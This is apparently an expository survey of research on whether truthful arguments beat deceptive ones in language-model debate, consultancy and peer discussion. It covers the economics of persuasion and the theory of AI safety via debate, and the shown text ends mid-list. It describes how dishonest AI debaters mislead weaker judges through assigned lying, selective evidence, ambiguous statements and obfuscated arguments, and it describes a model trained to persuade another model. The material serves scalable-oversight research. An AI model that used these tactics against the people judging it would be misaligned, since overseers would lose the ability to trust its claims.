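# Whether truthful arguments beat deceptive ones when language models persuade one another

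## What counts as truth winning an argument

A language model can argue either side of most factual questions, and researchers have begun to have two models argue while a third decides between them. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) takes its questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong answers resemble common misconceptions. One question is whether sharks can get cancer. One model defends the correct answer, that they can. A second replies that they absolutely cannot, because they have a unique immune system. A third model, the judge, reads both answers in random order, picks the one it considers factually correct, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

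If the judge picks the first answer, truth has won, but we can't tell why from the verdict alone. The true side may have argued better because it had the facts to draw on. The judge may already have known about sharks, in which case it would have given the same answer without hearing any arguments. Or the model on the other side may have been a bad liar. The difference matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways weaker supervisors can judge the work of more capable systems. One proposal is to have two capable systems argue and let a weaker supervisor decide, which depends on the true side winning because it is true.

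### Debate, consultancy and peer discussion

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The judge may be a person or a model, and is usually less capable or less informed than the debaters. Most debates run for several rounds so that each side can rebut the other. The shark exchange is a very short debate, with one turn each and no rebuttal.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a one-sided comparison, to measure what a second debater adds. A single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge can ask questions and then decides, without being told whether the consultant's answer is correct. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where a rater who cannot tell true from false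 rewards whatever sounds true.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two variants of consultancy. Ensembled consultancy averages the results of two separate consultancies, one for each answer. Double consultancy shows the judge both sets of speeches together, but neither speaker has replied to the other. Comparing debate with double consultancy isolates the effect of refutation, because the judge gets both cases either way. Judged by whether the speakers answer each other, the shark exchange is closer to double consultancy than to a full debate.

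In peer discussion, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, with no judge. Many papers call this "multi-agent debate", but the models need not have sides to defend and nobody rules on the outcome, so it is clearer to keep "debate" for the judged form. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* makes the same distinction between copies of a model that converge on an answer and debaters who try to convince a judge. All these arrangements have a persuader, the model that argues, and a target, whose answer may change. Each member of a peer discussion is both, while a judge is only a target.

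### Speakers on the false side

A mistaken speaker argues for a false answer because it believes that answer. It passes on the reasoning that misled it, and a good objection may change its mind. An assigned speaker defends an answer the experimenter chose, whatever it believes. Debates and consultancies mostly use assigned speakers because the experimenter needs someone to argue for the wrong answer. A deceptive agent is instructed to make others accept an answer known to be false, or is rewarded for doing so.

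The last two overlap. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, told their consultants that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. A speaker that receives this instruction, has the full source text and is assigned to defend the wrong answer is effectively a deceiver.

Listeners may be unable to tell honest mistakes from deliberate deception. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told which answer to argue for. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. At the end, these participants rated two explanations on a seven-point scale and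 found them about equally likely. The average rating was 5.7 for the model having made honest errors and 5.9 for somebody having instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

The distinction still matters in experiments because results for one kind of speaker may not apply to another. A speaker assigned a position may argue half-heartedly for something it would never have said unprompted, while a mistaken speaker has no reason to hold back.

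### The truth advantage as a number

Let $p_T$ be the rate at which a persuader succeeds when it argues for the true answer, and $p_F$ the rate at which it succeeds when it argues for the false one. Success means that the target ends up choosing the persuader's answer. The truth advantage is the difference,

$$p_T - p_F,$$

with the persuader's skill, effort and evidence the same in both cases. That last condition is the hard part, and few experiments meet it fully.

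In practice, "true" means whatever the answer key marks as correct. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges were trying to pick the answer the question writer had marked, so a debate about a story was partly a debate about what the writer had in mind. After each debate they asked the debaters how correct the official answer was, and the debaters called it totally ambiguous 10% of the time and wrong to some degree another 3%. From this the researchers estimated that no judge could exceed about 92.5% accuracy. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, raised a broader objection. She told Quanta Magazine that the tests use questions with clearly right and wrong answers, which many real questions don't have.

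Most papers on debate and consultancy report the judge's accuracy instead of $p_T$ and $p_F$. The link between them is simple when there are two answers to choose from and the consultant argues for each equally often. In half of the sessions the consultant argues for the truth, and the judge is right whenever the consultant succeeds, which happens at rate $p_T$. In the other half the judge is right whenever the consultant fails, at rate $1 - p_F$. So

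$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}p_T + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_F) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_T - p_F).$$

The truth advantage is therefore twice the distance between accuracy and 50%. Model judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies scored 54%, a truth advantage of only 8 points. This figure doesn't show how often judges believe consultants overall. A judge who believes the true consultant 58% of the time and the false one 50% of the time scores 54%, and so does a far more gullible judge who believes them 96% and 88% of the time.

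Michael and colleagues do give the split, and it is instructive. When GPT-4 was the consultant, human judges were right 74% of the time if it argued for the true answer and 87% of the time if it argued for the false one. That makes $p_T$ 74% and $p_F$ only 13%, a truth advantage of 61 points, and the formula returns an accuracy of 80.5% against the 80% that they report. Skilled human consultants deceived the judges in 40% of the sessions where they had the false answer. Overall accuracy with them was 74%, so the advantage was about 48 points. The better arguers had the smaller truth advantage. (The samples were small, 76 and 96 sessions, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.)

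The same formula holds for a debate between two copies of one model that write their arguments at the same time. The judge sees the same transcript whichever copy counts as the persuader, so $p_F$ is $1 - p_T$ and accuracy equals $p_T$. A judge who scores 76% on such debates gives the true side an advantage of 52 points. Truth may not account for the whole difference between this and the 8 points from consultancy, because a judge always sees the case for the correct answer in a debate but only half of the time in a consultancy.

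When the persuader may choose its own side, a judge can be highly accurate even if truth has no advantage. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) considers a hypothetical protocol in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The paper reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate on them. But the model would persuade the judge 100% of the time whether its answer was right or wrong, so the truth advantage is zero.

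Their own measure, the agent score difference, is closely related to $p_T - p_F$. It is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after a case for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after a case for that answer. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, which are also 20 points apart, it is about 1.1.

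### What the judge knew already

If a judge answers 80% of the questions correctly alone and ignores the consultant, a consultant arguing for the true answer will appear to succeed 80% of the time, and one arguing for the false answer 20% of the time. This is a truth advantage of 60 points, even though no persuasion has taken place. In general, a judge with unaided accuracy $b$ shows an advantage of $2b - 1$ before hearing any arguments, so accuracy after the arguments means little unless we also know the accuracy before them.

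Some experiments are designed to keep the judge's starting probability near 50%. In a hidden-text setting, the debaters have read a source that the judge cannot see, and if the source is obscure fiction, the judge can hardly know the answer. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories, and in 91% of their debates the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. In a shared-material setting, where the judge sees the same problem as the debaters and differs from them only in being less capable, the starting probability can take any value.

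Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the topics were little-known scientific and technological developments. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .068). The later figures alone would give truth advantages of about 81 and 58 points, which both look like large wins for truth. Compared with the judges' answers before the debate, however, debate raised the truth advantage by 11 points with GPT-5.2 and probably lowered it by 13 with Claude Sonnet 4.

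Comparing accuracy before and after also weakens a consultancy result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. The final accuracy of 60.0% would suggest a 20-point advantage for truth over falsehood, but accuracy had fallen from 61.4%. With debate, it rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

A judge's unaided score also has a weakness as a baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a judge who has read no arguments has also received less information, most obviously when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. Almost any exchange that passes on some of the text will beat that baseline, so beating it shows that the judge learned something, but not that the protocol rewards honesty.

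### Flips and base rates

Another way to remove the effect of prior knowledge is to look only at targets who initially disagree with the persuader. A beneficial flip is a change from a wrong answer to a correct one, and a harmful flip is the reverse. In the last conversation of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer. People gave up wrong answers 76% of the time and correct answers 82% of the time, but the difference was not significant, so truth gave the adviser no measurable help there.

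Peer discussions have no judge whose accuracy can be reported, so researchers look at flips there too, and these are easy to misread. In a group of 100 agents, for example, 80 might start with the correct answer. If 10% of those 80 change to a wrong answer after discussion and 30% of the other 20 change to the correct one, there are 8 harmful flips and 6 beneficial ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though wrong agents were three times as likely to change their answer as correct ones.

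Accuracy fell because there were four times as many correct agents to lose as wrong ones to win over, and a threefold difference in rates cannot make up for that. If a share $a$ of agents starts correct, discussion raises accuracy only when the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate exceeds $a/(1-a)$. With the same two rates, accuracy stays the same if 75 agents start correct and rises to 60% if 50 do. Someone running such a group can therefore use the counts to judge whether the discussion was worth having, but the rates bear on whether true arguments change minds more readily than false ones. A paper that reports only one of the two leaves the other question unanswered.

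Even the rates can mislead. In a group with 80 correct members, a wrong agent reads mostly correct answers from its peers, so simply following the majority would push the beneficial rate above the harmful one even if true arguments were no more persuasive. A fairer comparison puts correct and wrong agents in the same position. Carro and colleagues looked at judges who were in the minority when their panel deliberated. On panels without diversity, correct minority judges gave up their answers more often than wrong ones did, even when the correct ones had been more confident, but on diverse panels the pattern reversed.

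Confidence is another complication, because an unsure agent may switch for hardly any reason. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a chance rate of $(1 - c)/2$, where $c$ is the target's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no confidence. Their participants' average confidence before the last conversation was 21%, which puts the chance rate near 40%. If the agents who start wrong are also less confident, as seems likely in many groups, some of the switches behind a high beneficial rate happen by chance.

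### What else can pass for a truth advantage

A true argument can seem more persuasive than it is when the target already knows something about the subject. Differences between the persuaders can also create this impression, or hide a real advantage for truth. Honesty training makes some models poor liars. Michael and colleagues suspected that this explained GPT-4's weak performance as a dishonest consultant, and Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters and consultants often conceded when defending the wrong answer. Instructions can also call for unequal effort. Agarwal and Khanna asked the model with the true answer for a concise, neutral explanation and the model with the false one for a forceful, emotional argument that admitted no doubt. A tool that checks evidence can also affect the result. Khan and colleagues' software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story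 word for word, and without the quotations judges did worse because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

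## Economic models of cheap talk and checkable evidence

Game theory helps explain why Khan and colleagues' judges did worse without verified quotations. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled speakers who have a stake in what their listener decides. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into models where speakers can say anything without penalty and models where they can withhold information but cannot lie. Listeners learn far more of the truth in the second kind.

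### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and that the listener cannot check. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A speaker knows some number, such as the quality of an investment, and sends a message to a listener, whose decision then affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing behaviour alone, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found incorrect statements in one of its proofs and repaired them. The theorem stands.)

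Suppose that the number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to guess it exactly, and the speaker wants the guess to be too high by an amount $b$. Exact reports can't survive, because a speaker whom the listener believed would exaggerate every time. A coarse report of "low" or "high" can. If the two meet at a cut-off $c$, the listener guesses $c/2$ after "low" and $(1+c)/2$ after "high". A speaker whose number is exactly $c$ must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred guess, $c+b$, lies halfway between the listener's guesses:

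$$c + b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{c}{2} + \tfrac{1+c}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad c = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the speaker says "low" only when the number is below 0.3. At $b = 0.25$ the cut-off reaches zero, so the speaker always says "high" and the listener learns nothing.

A persuader arguing for one of two answers wants the target to choose that answer whether it is true or false. If one message worked better than another, the persuader would send it in both cases. The target would then receive the same message either way, so $p_T = p_F$ and the truth advantage is zero.

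Adding an opponent doesn't change this if both sides can only talk. Each side can send the same messages and wants the same verdict whichever answer is true. They therefore play the same zero-sum game in either case, with the same value, which is the chance that the judge picks the first speaker's answer. More information can get through when the speakers' interests only partly conflict. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) cites a 2002 result by the economist Marco Battaglini, in which two cheap talkers can generally reveal everything when the question has several dimensions.

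Real arguments are rarely pure cheap talk. Khan and colleagues saw some models concede when they had the wrong answer, so lying seems harder for them than telling the truth. A judge can also check parts of an argument by following a calculation or looking up a quotation.

### Evidence that a speaker can hide but not fake

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. His commission grows with the quantity he sells. Milgrom proved that the salesman nevertheless discloses everything relevant to the purchase, including bad news.

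This reasoning is called the unravelling argument. In a small example, a persuader holds a test report on its claim. The report gives the probability that the claim is true as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, each equally likely. The persuader wants the judge to assign the claim the highest possible probability, and the judge knows that the report exists.

1. If persuaders never showed their reports, the judge would assume the average, 50%. Persuaders with 70% or 90% would do better by showing theirs.
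2. Silence would then come only from persuaders with 10%, 30% or 50%, and the judge would lower the estimate to 30%. Now the persuader with 50% gains by showing its report.
3. That leaves 10% and 30%, with an average of 20%, so the persuader with 30% shows its report too.
4. Only the persuader with 10% has nothing to gain, and the judge reads its silence as exactly 10%.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always tell the buyer everything, so he will be vague only if that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. The estimate is therefore never too low. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so they can't be too high in some cases unless they are too low in others. Since they are never too low, they are never too high either.

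The argument works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Suppose half of all persuaders have no report and cannot prove it. Persuaders whose reports show 10% or 30% can then stay silent and pass as having no report. The judge's estimate after silence is about 41%, a weighted average of 50% for persuaders with no report and 10% or 30% for those hiding one. Persuaders with 50% or more still show their reports, but the unravelling stops there. Milgrom mentioned uncertainty about how much the seller knows as a promising extension but did not explore it.

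He solved a version in which the buyer can take in only a few of the facts. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A debater with a long story to quote from and a tight word limit is in much the same position as the salesman.

### Opponents with the same evidence

All this is demanding for the judge, who has to work out why a persuader might be silent. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between speakers could make the judge's task easier. If the judge is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the speakers' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication when the speakers' interests are sufficiently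 opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants it known.

The test report example shows why an opponent helps. A naive judge stays at 50% whenever nobody produces the report. If the only persuader wants the judge's probability to be high, they hide a report that gives 10%, and the judge still believes 50%. Suppose an opponent has the same report and wants the probability to be low. The persuader then shows the report if it gives 70% or 90%, and the opponent shows it if it gives 10% or 30%. If it gives 50%, neither gains by showing it, and the judge is right anyway. An opponent without access to the report would not help.

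Opponents also need enough time to present what they know. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treated debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed debaters. They looked for the rules that give the listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion when the debate has to be short. In their model, a question has several aspects, each favouring one side, and the right answer is the side that most aspects favour. The debaters know every aspect but can mention only a few.

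Five aspects give 32 possible patterns, which we assume are equally likely. In the simplest case, a single debater has time for two arguments. If any two favourable aspects are enough to win, the debater wins wrongly in all ten patterns where exactly two aspects favour it. The listener can do better by announcing that the debater must show either two of the first three aspects or both of the last two. A debater with at least three favourable aspects always has such a pair, but one with exactly two has it in only four of the ten patterns, so the errors drop from ten to four.

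If each side makes one argument in turn, the number of errors can fall to three, but only if the listener restricts what counts as a reply. The following rule achieves this.

| First debater's argument | Replies that defeat it |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 3 |

Under this rule, the first debater wins 15 of the 16 patterns in which it is right and 2 of the 16 in which it is wrong, a truth advantage of 81 percentage points. The rule lets a reply from aspect 4 defeat an argument from aspect 3 but not one from aspect 1. If any true point on the other side defeated any argument, the first debater would win only when all five aspects favoured it, and the listener would be wrong in 15 of the 32 patterns. A second speaker therefore helps a listener little unless the listener asks whether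 the reply bears on the argument.

### Misleading without a false statement

A persuader who neither lies nor hides anything can still mislead if it controls which evidence is produced. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt, and a judge wants to decide correctly. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

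With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An implicated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for a conviction because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite knowing that 70 are innocent.

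The judge also knows that the prosecutor designed the test to maximise convictions, but this doesn't help. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's probability of guilt average out to the original 30%, and it does, because it is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%. The prosecutor can therefore arrange for as many cases as possible to land exactly on the threshold for conviction. For any prior $\mu$ below one half, he can get a conviction rate of at most $2\mu$.

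This example also shows a weakness in the truth advantage as a measure. The judge convicts 100% of guilty defendants and 43% of innocent ones, which gives truth an advantage of 57 points. Yet the judge decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same number as by acquitting everyone, because the test adds 30 correct convictions and 30 wrongful ones.

When the salesman stays silent, a sceptical buyer can infer what he is hiding. This does not work against the prosecutor, who hides nothing. Most debaters in the hidden-text experiments resemble the salesman, since they have read the whole story and choose what to show. A model that decides which searches or experiments to run would be closer to the prosecutor.

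### What a rival persuader changes

The prosecutor's test leaves 60 defendants at a 50% probability of guilt. If a defence lawyer can commission any test that the prosecutor can, the defence gains by ordering one that separates the innocent from the guilty among those 60. As long as the judge is uncertain, the defence wants more evidence if the judge would convict, and the prosecutor wants more if the judge would acquit. Both sides run out of reasons to order another test only when the judge has full information and convicts just the 30 who are guilty. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this result for speakers with exactly opposed interests and access to the same evidence.

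Their theorem requires that each speaker be able to bring about any more informative outcome alone, whatever the others reveal. When this condition fails, competition can make the listener worse informed. They illustrate this with two drug companies that can each reveal only how well their own drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if the chance that it is highly effective exceeds 50%. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one reveals, its share drops to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because most patients learn that its drug won't work well for them, and the less demanding half of those patients buy the rival's drug. If both revealed, each would sell to 34%, but each does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does.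 If each company could also publish results about its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica make two other assumptions that matter for debates between language models. The first is that speakers move simultaneously. They warn that the outcome can differ when information comes out in stages, as in most debates, because each speaker may stay quiet for fear of what a reply would reveal. The second is that no speaker can bury the other's evidence under useless messages, which is more plausible when the judge is an ideal reasoner than when it is a model reading a long transcript.

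### Language models in the persuader's role

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to build environments for testing and training models as persuaders. They took claims on contested topics from four collections of human arguments, including debate.org and the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One model argued for a claim, and another rated its own stance on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The persuader's gain was the rise in that rating after either one message or three rounds. The test set contained 475 items.

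With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the target, single messages had little effect. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.23 points on average. Over three rounds it gained 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning on about 2,700 items to train a much smaller persuader, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it for persuading Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested it on two targets not used in training. The table gives average gains after one message and after three rounds for the first of the two training algorithms they tried.

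| Target | DeepSeek-R1 | Small model before training | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 / 1.27 | −0.01 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 / 1.81 | 1.21 / 1.34 | 1.45 / 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 / 1.06 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.71 / 0.86 |

Training also helped against the unfamiliar targets, so the small model had learned more than how to persuade one particular model. But the choice of target mattered at least as much as the persuader's skill. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral-7B with one message about as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B in three rounds.

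How closely the experiment follows the theory is less clear. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor commits to a test before he knows its result and must report that result honestly. Cheng and You's persuaders wrote free text arguing for one side, which looks more like the salesman's position, or even cheap talk. The prediction that persuasion works best on targets with intermediate beliefs roughly held, since gains were generally larger when the target's prior confidence in the claim was medium to high. But the claims were matters of opinion with no established correct answers, so we can't tell from the gains whether truth helped.

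### The sceptical listener

The judge in these models knows what the speaker wants and allows for it. Unravelling depends entirely on this, because a judge who doesn't ask why the persuader is silent will never lower the estimate. Cheng and You's targets may have been less careful. If a target's ratings simply tracked well-calibrated beliefs, no persuader could raise them on average, since Bayes' rule keeps the average belief where it started. Mistral-7B's ratings rose 1.21 points after one message from a weak persuader, which looks more like taking the argument at face value. This isn't proof, because ratings needn't change in proportion to beliefs, just as the prosecutor raised the conviction rate without raising the average belief in guilt.

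Cheng and You acknowledge that language models can make incoherent judgments and are not the fully rational receivers of the theory. However, they asked 45 people to review 149 transcripts and concluded that the target's changes of stance were reasonable in direction and size. The target in those transcripts was Llama-3.1-8B, though, the least persuadable of the three models. A direct test of whether a target discounts a message because of the speaker's motive would show it the same message several times and change only what it is told about that motive. People are not a high standard for comparison, since participants in Jones and colleagues' study couldn't tell deception from honest error.

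The theory also assumes that the listener can check evidence without effort. Software can verify a debater's quotations, but what the debater says about them is still mostly cheap talk. In computer-science models of debate, when an argument is too long for the judge to check, the opponent picks out one disputed step at a time until the judge can settle the dispute.

How much an opponent adds should therefore depend on the judge. A sceptical judge who knows what evidence exists can get most of it out of one advocate, so a second adds little. A single advocate can easily mislead a judge who takes arguments at face value, so that judge has much more to gain from an opponent with the same evidence.

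## Debate games with a weak judge in theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that people could supervise models more capable than themselves by having two such models argue with each other. Each model receives the same question and gives an answer, then the two take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each model's only goal is to win.

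The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others. Their debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. For a test, though, Irving and colleagues assign one side to lie. If the honest side beats every liar, a model that learns whatever wins should learn to be honest.

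Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If the first debater then switches to Hawaii, it has given up on Alaska and loses. The debate therefore follows a single line of objections and replies, and leaves most possible arguments about Alaska and Bali unexplored. Irving and colleagues argue that if both sides make their strongest point at every turn, this line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game.

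### A false total and twenty halvings

Another of their examples, simplified here, shows why a liar might lose. A list contains 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one. The first debater claims the numbers add up to 5,000,000, but the true total is 4,999,994.

1. The liar has to state a total for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two add up to 5,000,000, and the liar loses immediately if they don't.
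2. Two correct totals could not add up to a wrong one, so at least one of the halves is wrong. The opponent knows the list and says which.
3. The liar now gives totals for the two halves of that half, and the judge again checks the addition.
4. After 20 halvings, one number is left, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. The liar has committed to a false value for it, and the judge looks it up.

The judge has done 20 additions and looked up one number. If the first debater had told the truth, the opponent could have challenged any of the halves and the final number would still have matched the one the judge looked up. With perfect play, the first debater always succeeds with the true total and never with a false one, so the truth advantage is 100 points, the maximum. Each subtotal would be cheap talk by itself, but here it commits the liar to something the judge can eventually check.

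This depends on the opponent knowing the correct subtotals. They are easy to compute for a million numbers, but in Irving and colleagues' version the debaters count the primes below $2^n$. The best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, or more than $10^{30}$ when $n = 200$. The judge would still need only 200 additions and a quick test of whether one number is prime.

### What the judge can decide

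Computer scientists count a method as practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater presents an argument unopposed and the judge only has to check it, the judge can answer the questions in the class NP. A typical example is a large sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check once filled in.

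With an opponent, an argument also has to survive every reply. Write $H$ for the judge's rule, $q$ for the question and $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ for the statements. The first debater can force a win if

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1.$$

The first debater can force a win if there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a next statement, and so on until the judge rules for the first debater. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge decide every question in PSPACE. This class contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger, though nobody has proved this. Working out perfect play in Go, with a limit on the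 number of moves, is a problem in PSPACE. A novice can't tell whether a first move is good, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished the game.

A single speaker, as in consultancy, can get equally far if the judge asks questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE question by putting random questions to one untrusted speaker with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem needs a mathematically exact problem, so it fails when steps depend on human judgement, which a speaker can consult but cannot write down as a formula. Competing speakers can still make the checking work in that case.

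Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies because the results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed rule without error. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that recognised 59.4% of digits from six bright pixels chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image, named different digits and took turns revealing six pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could use whichever of nine false digits worked best. Part of the improvement came from giving the judge only two digits to choose between. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time.

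Like Milgrom's salesman, these debaters could select evidence but not fake it. The rules also kept them from using dark pixels as evidence. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the honest debater couldn't show the gap where an 8 would have a line.

### Errors that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems under versions of these rules. Dishonest debaters found several ways to escape, and the researchers changed the rules in response. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Against this they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to suit. (In debates between people, a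 teammate can play the copy.)

They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there must be a mistake but neither can find it.

Their example from formal logic shows how a liar can produce one. To defend a false claim $F$, the liar picks a statement $A$ that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. The liar claims that $A$ is true and that if $A$ is true, so is $F$. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, so exactly one of these two claims is wrong. To tell which, the opponent would have to settle $A$. The liar defends both claims by splitting them again with new statements that neither debater can settle, chosen so that a true claim splits into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds, the proof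 rests on 1,024 claims, one of which is false.

The opponent knows that $F$ is false but can only guess where the error is, and will guess right in one of every 1,024 debates on average. In the others, the judge checks a claim and finds it correct. A judge who checked claims at random would need to check 512 for an even chance of finding the error.

Now suppose an honest debater presents a sound proof with 1,024 steps, and a dishonest opponent insists that one step is wrong but can't say which. The judge hears much the same exchange as before. If the judge accepts long arguments whenever nobody can point to an error, the true claim succeeds every time and the false one succeeds 1,023 times out of 1,024, a truth advantage of 0.1 points. If the judge rejects all such arguments, the advantage is zero. The advantage can be this small even when the liar is no more skilled than its opponent.

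Factoring is a more familiar example. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater could claim that a composite 2,048-bit number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals, and claim that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can run a test and know that the number isn't prime, but choosing the right interval at every stage would require factoring it, and no efficient method for that is known. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality, so failing to find a factor proves little.

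Barnes and Christiano considered the physics arguments harder to expose. A liar would pick a subclaim that sounded like one an honest debater might make, and that was probably true if the liar's answer was right and about 50% likely if it was wrong. As far as they could tell, repeating this step produced a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. They wrote out less than half of two such arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

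Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only claims they could verify step by step with that power. Experts often know more than they could verify this way. A physicist who has spent years on similar problems may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano saw hope for two kinds of argument: those small enough to search for a flaw, and those so robust that they fail only if many steps are wrong. Doubly-efficient debate requires the complete argument in writing, while prover-estimator debate relies on robust arguments.

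### Writing the whole argument out

Debate is doubly efficient, in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense, if both the judge and the honest debater can do their work with limited computing power. In the simplest version:

1. The claimant carries out the whole task and writes down every step, including the points that call for human judgement.
2. The challenger reads the text and either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
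3. The judge checks only that step, and the result decides the debate.

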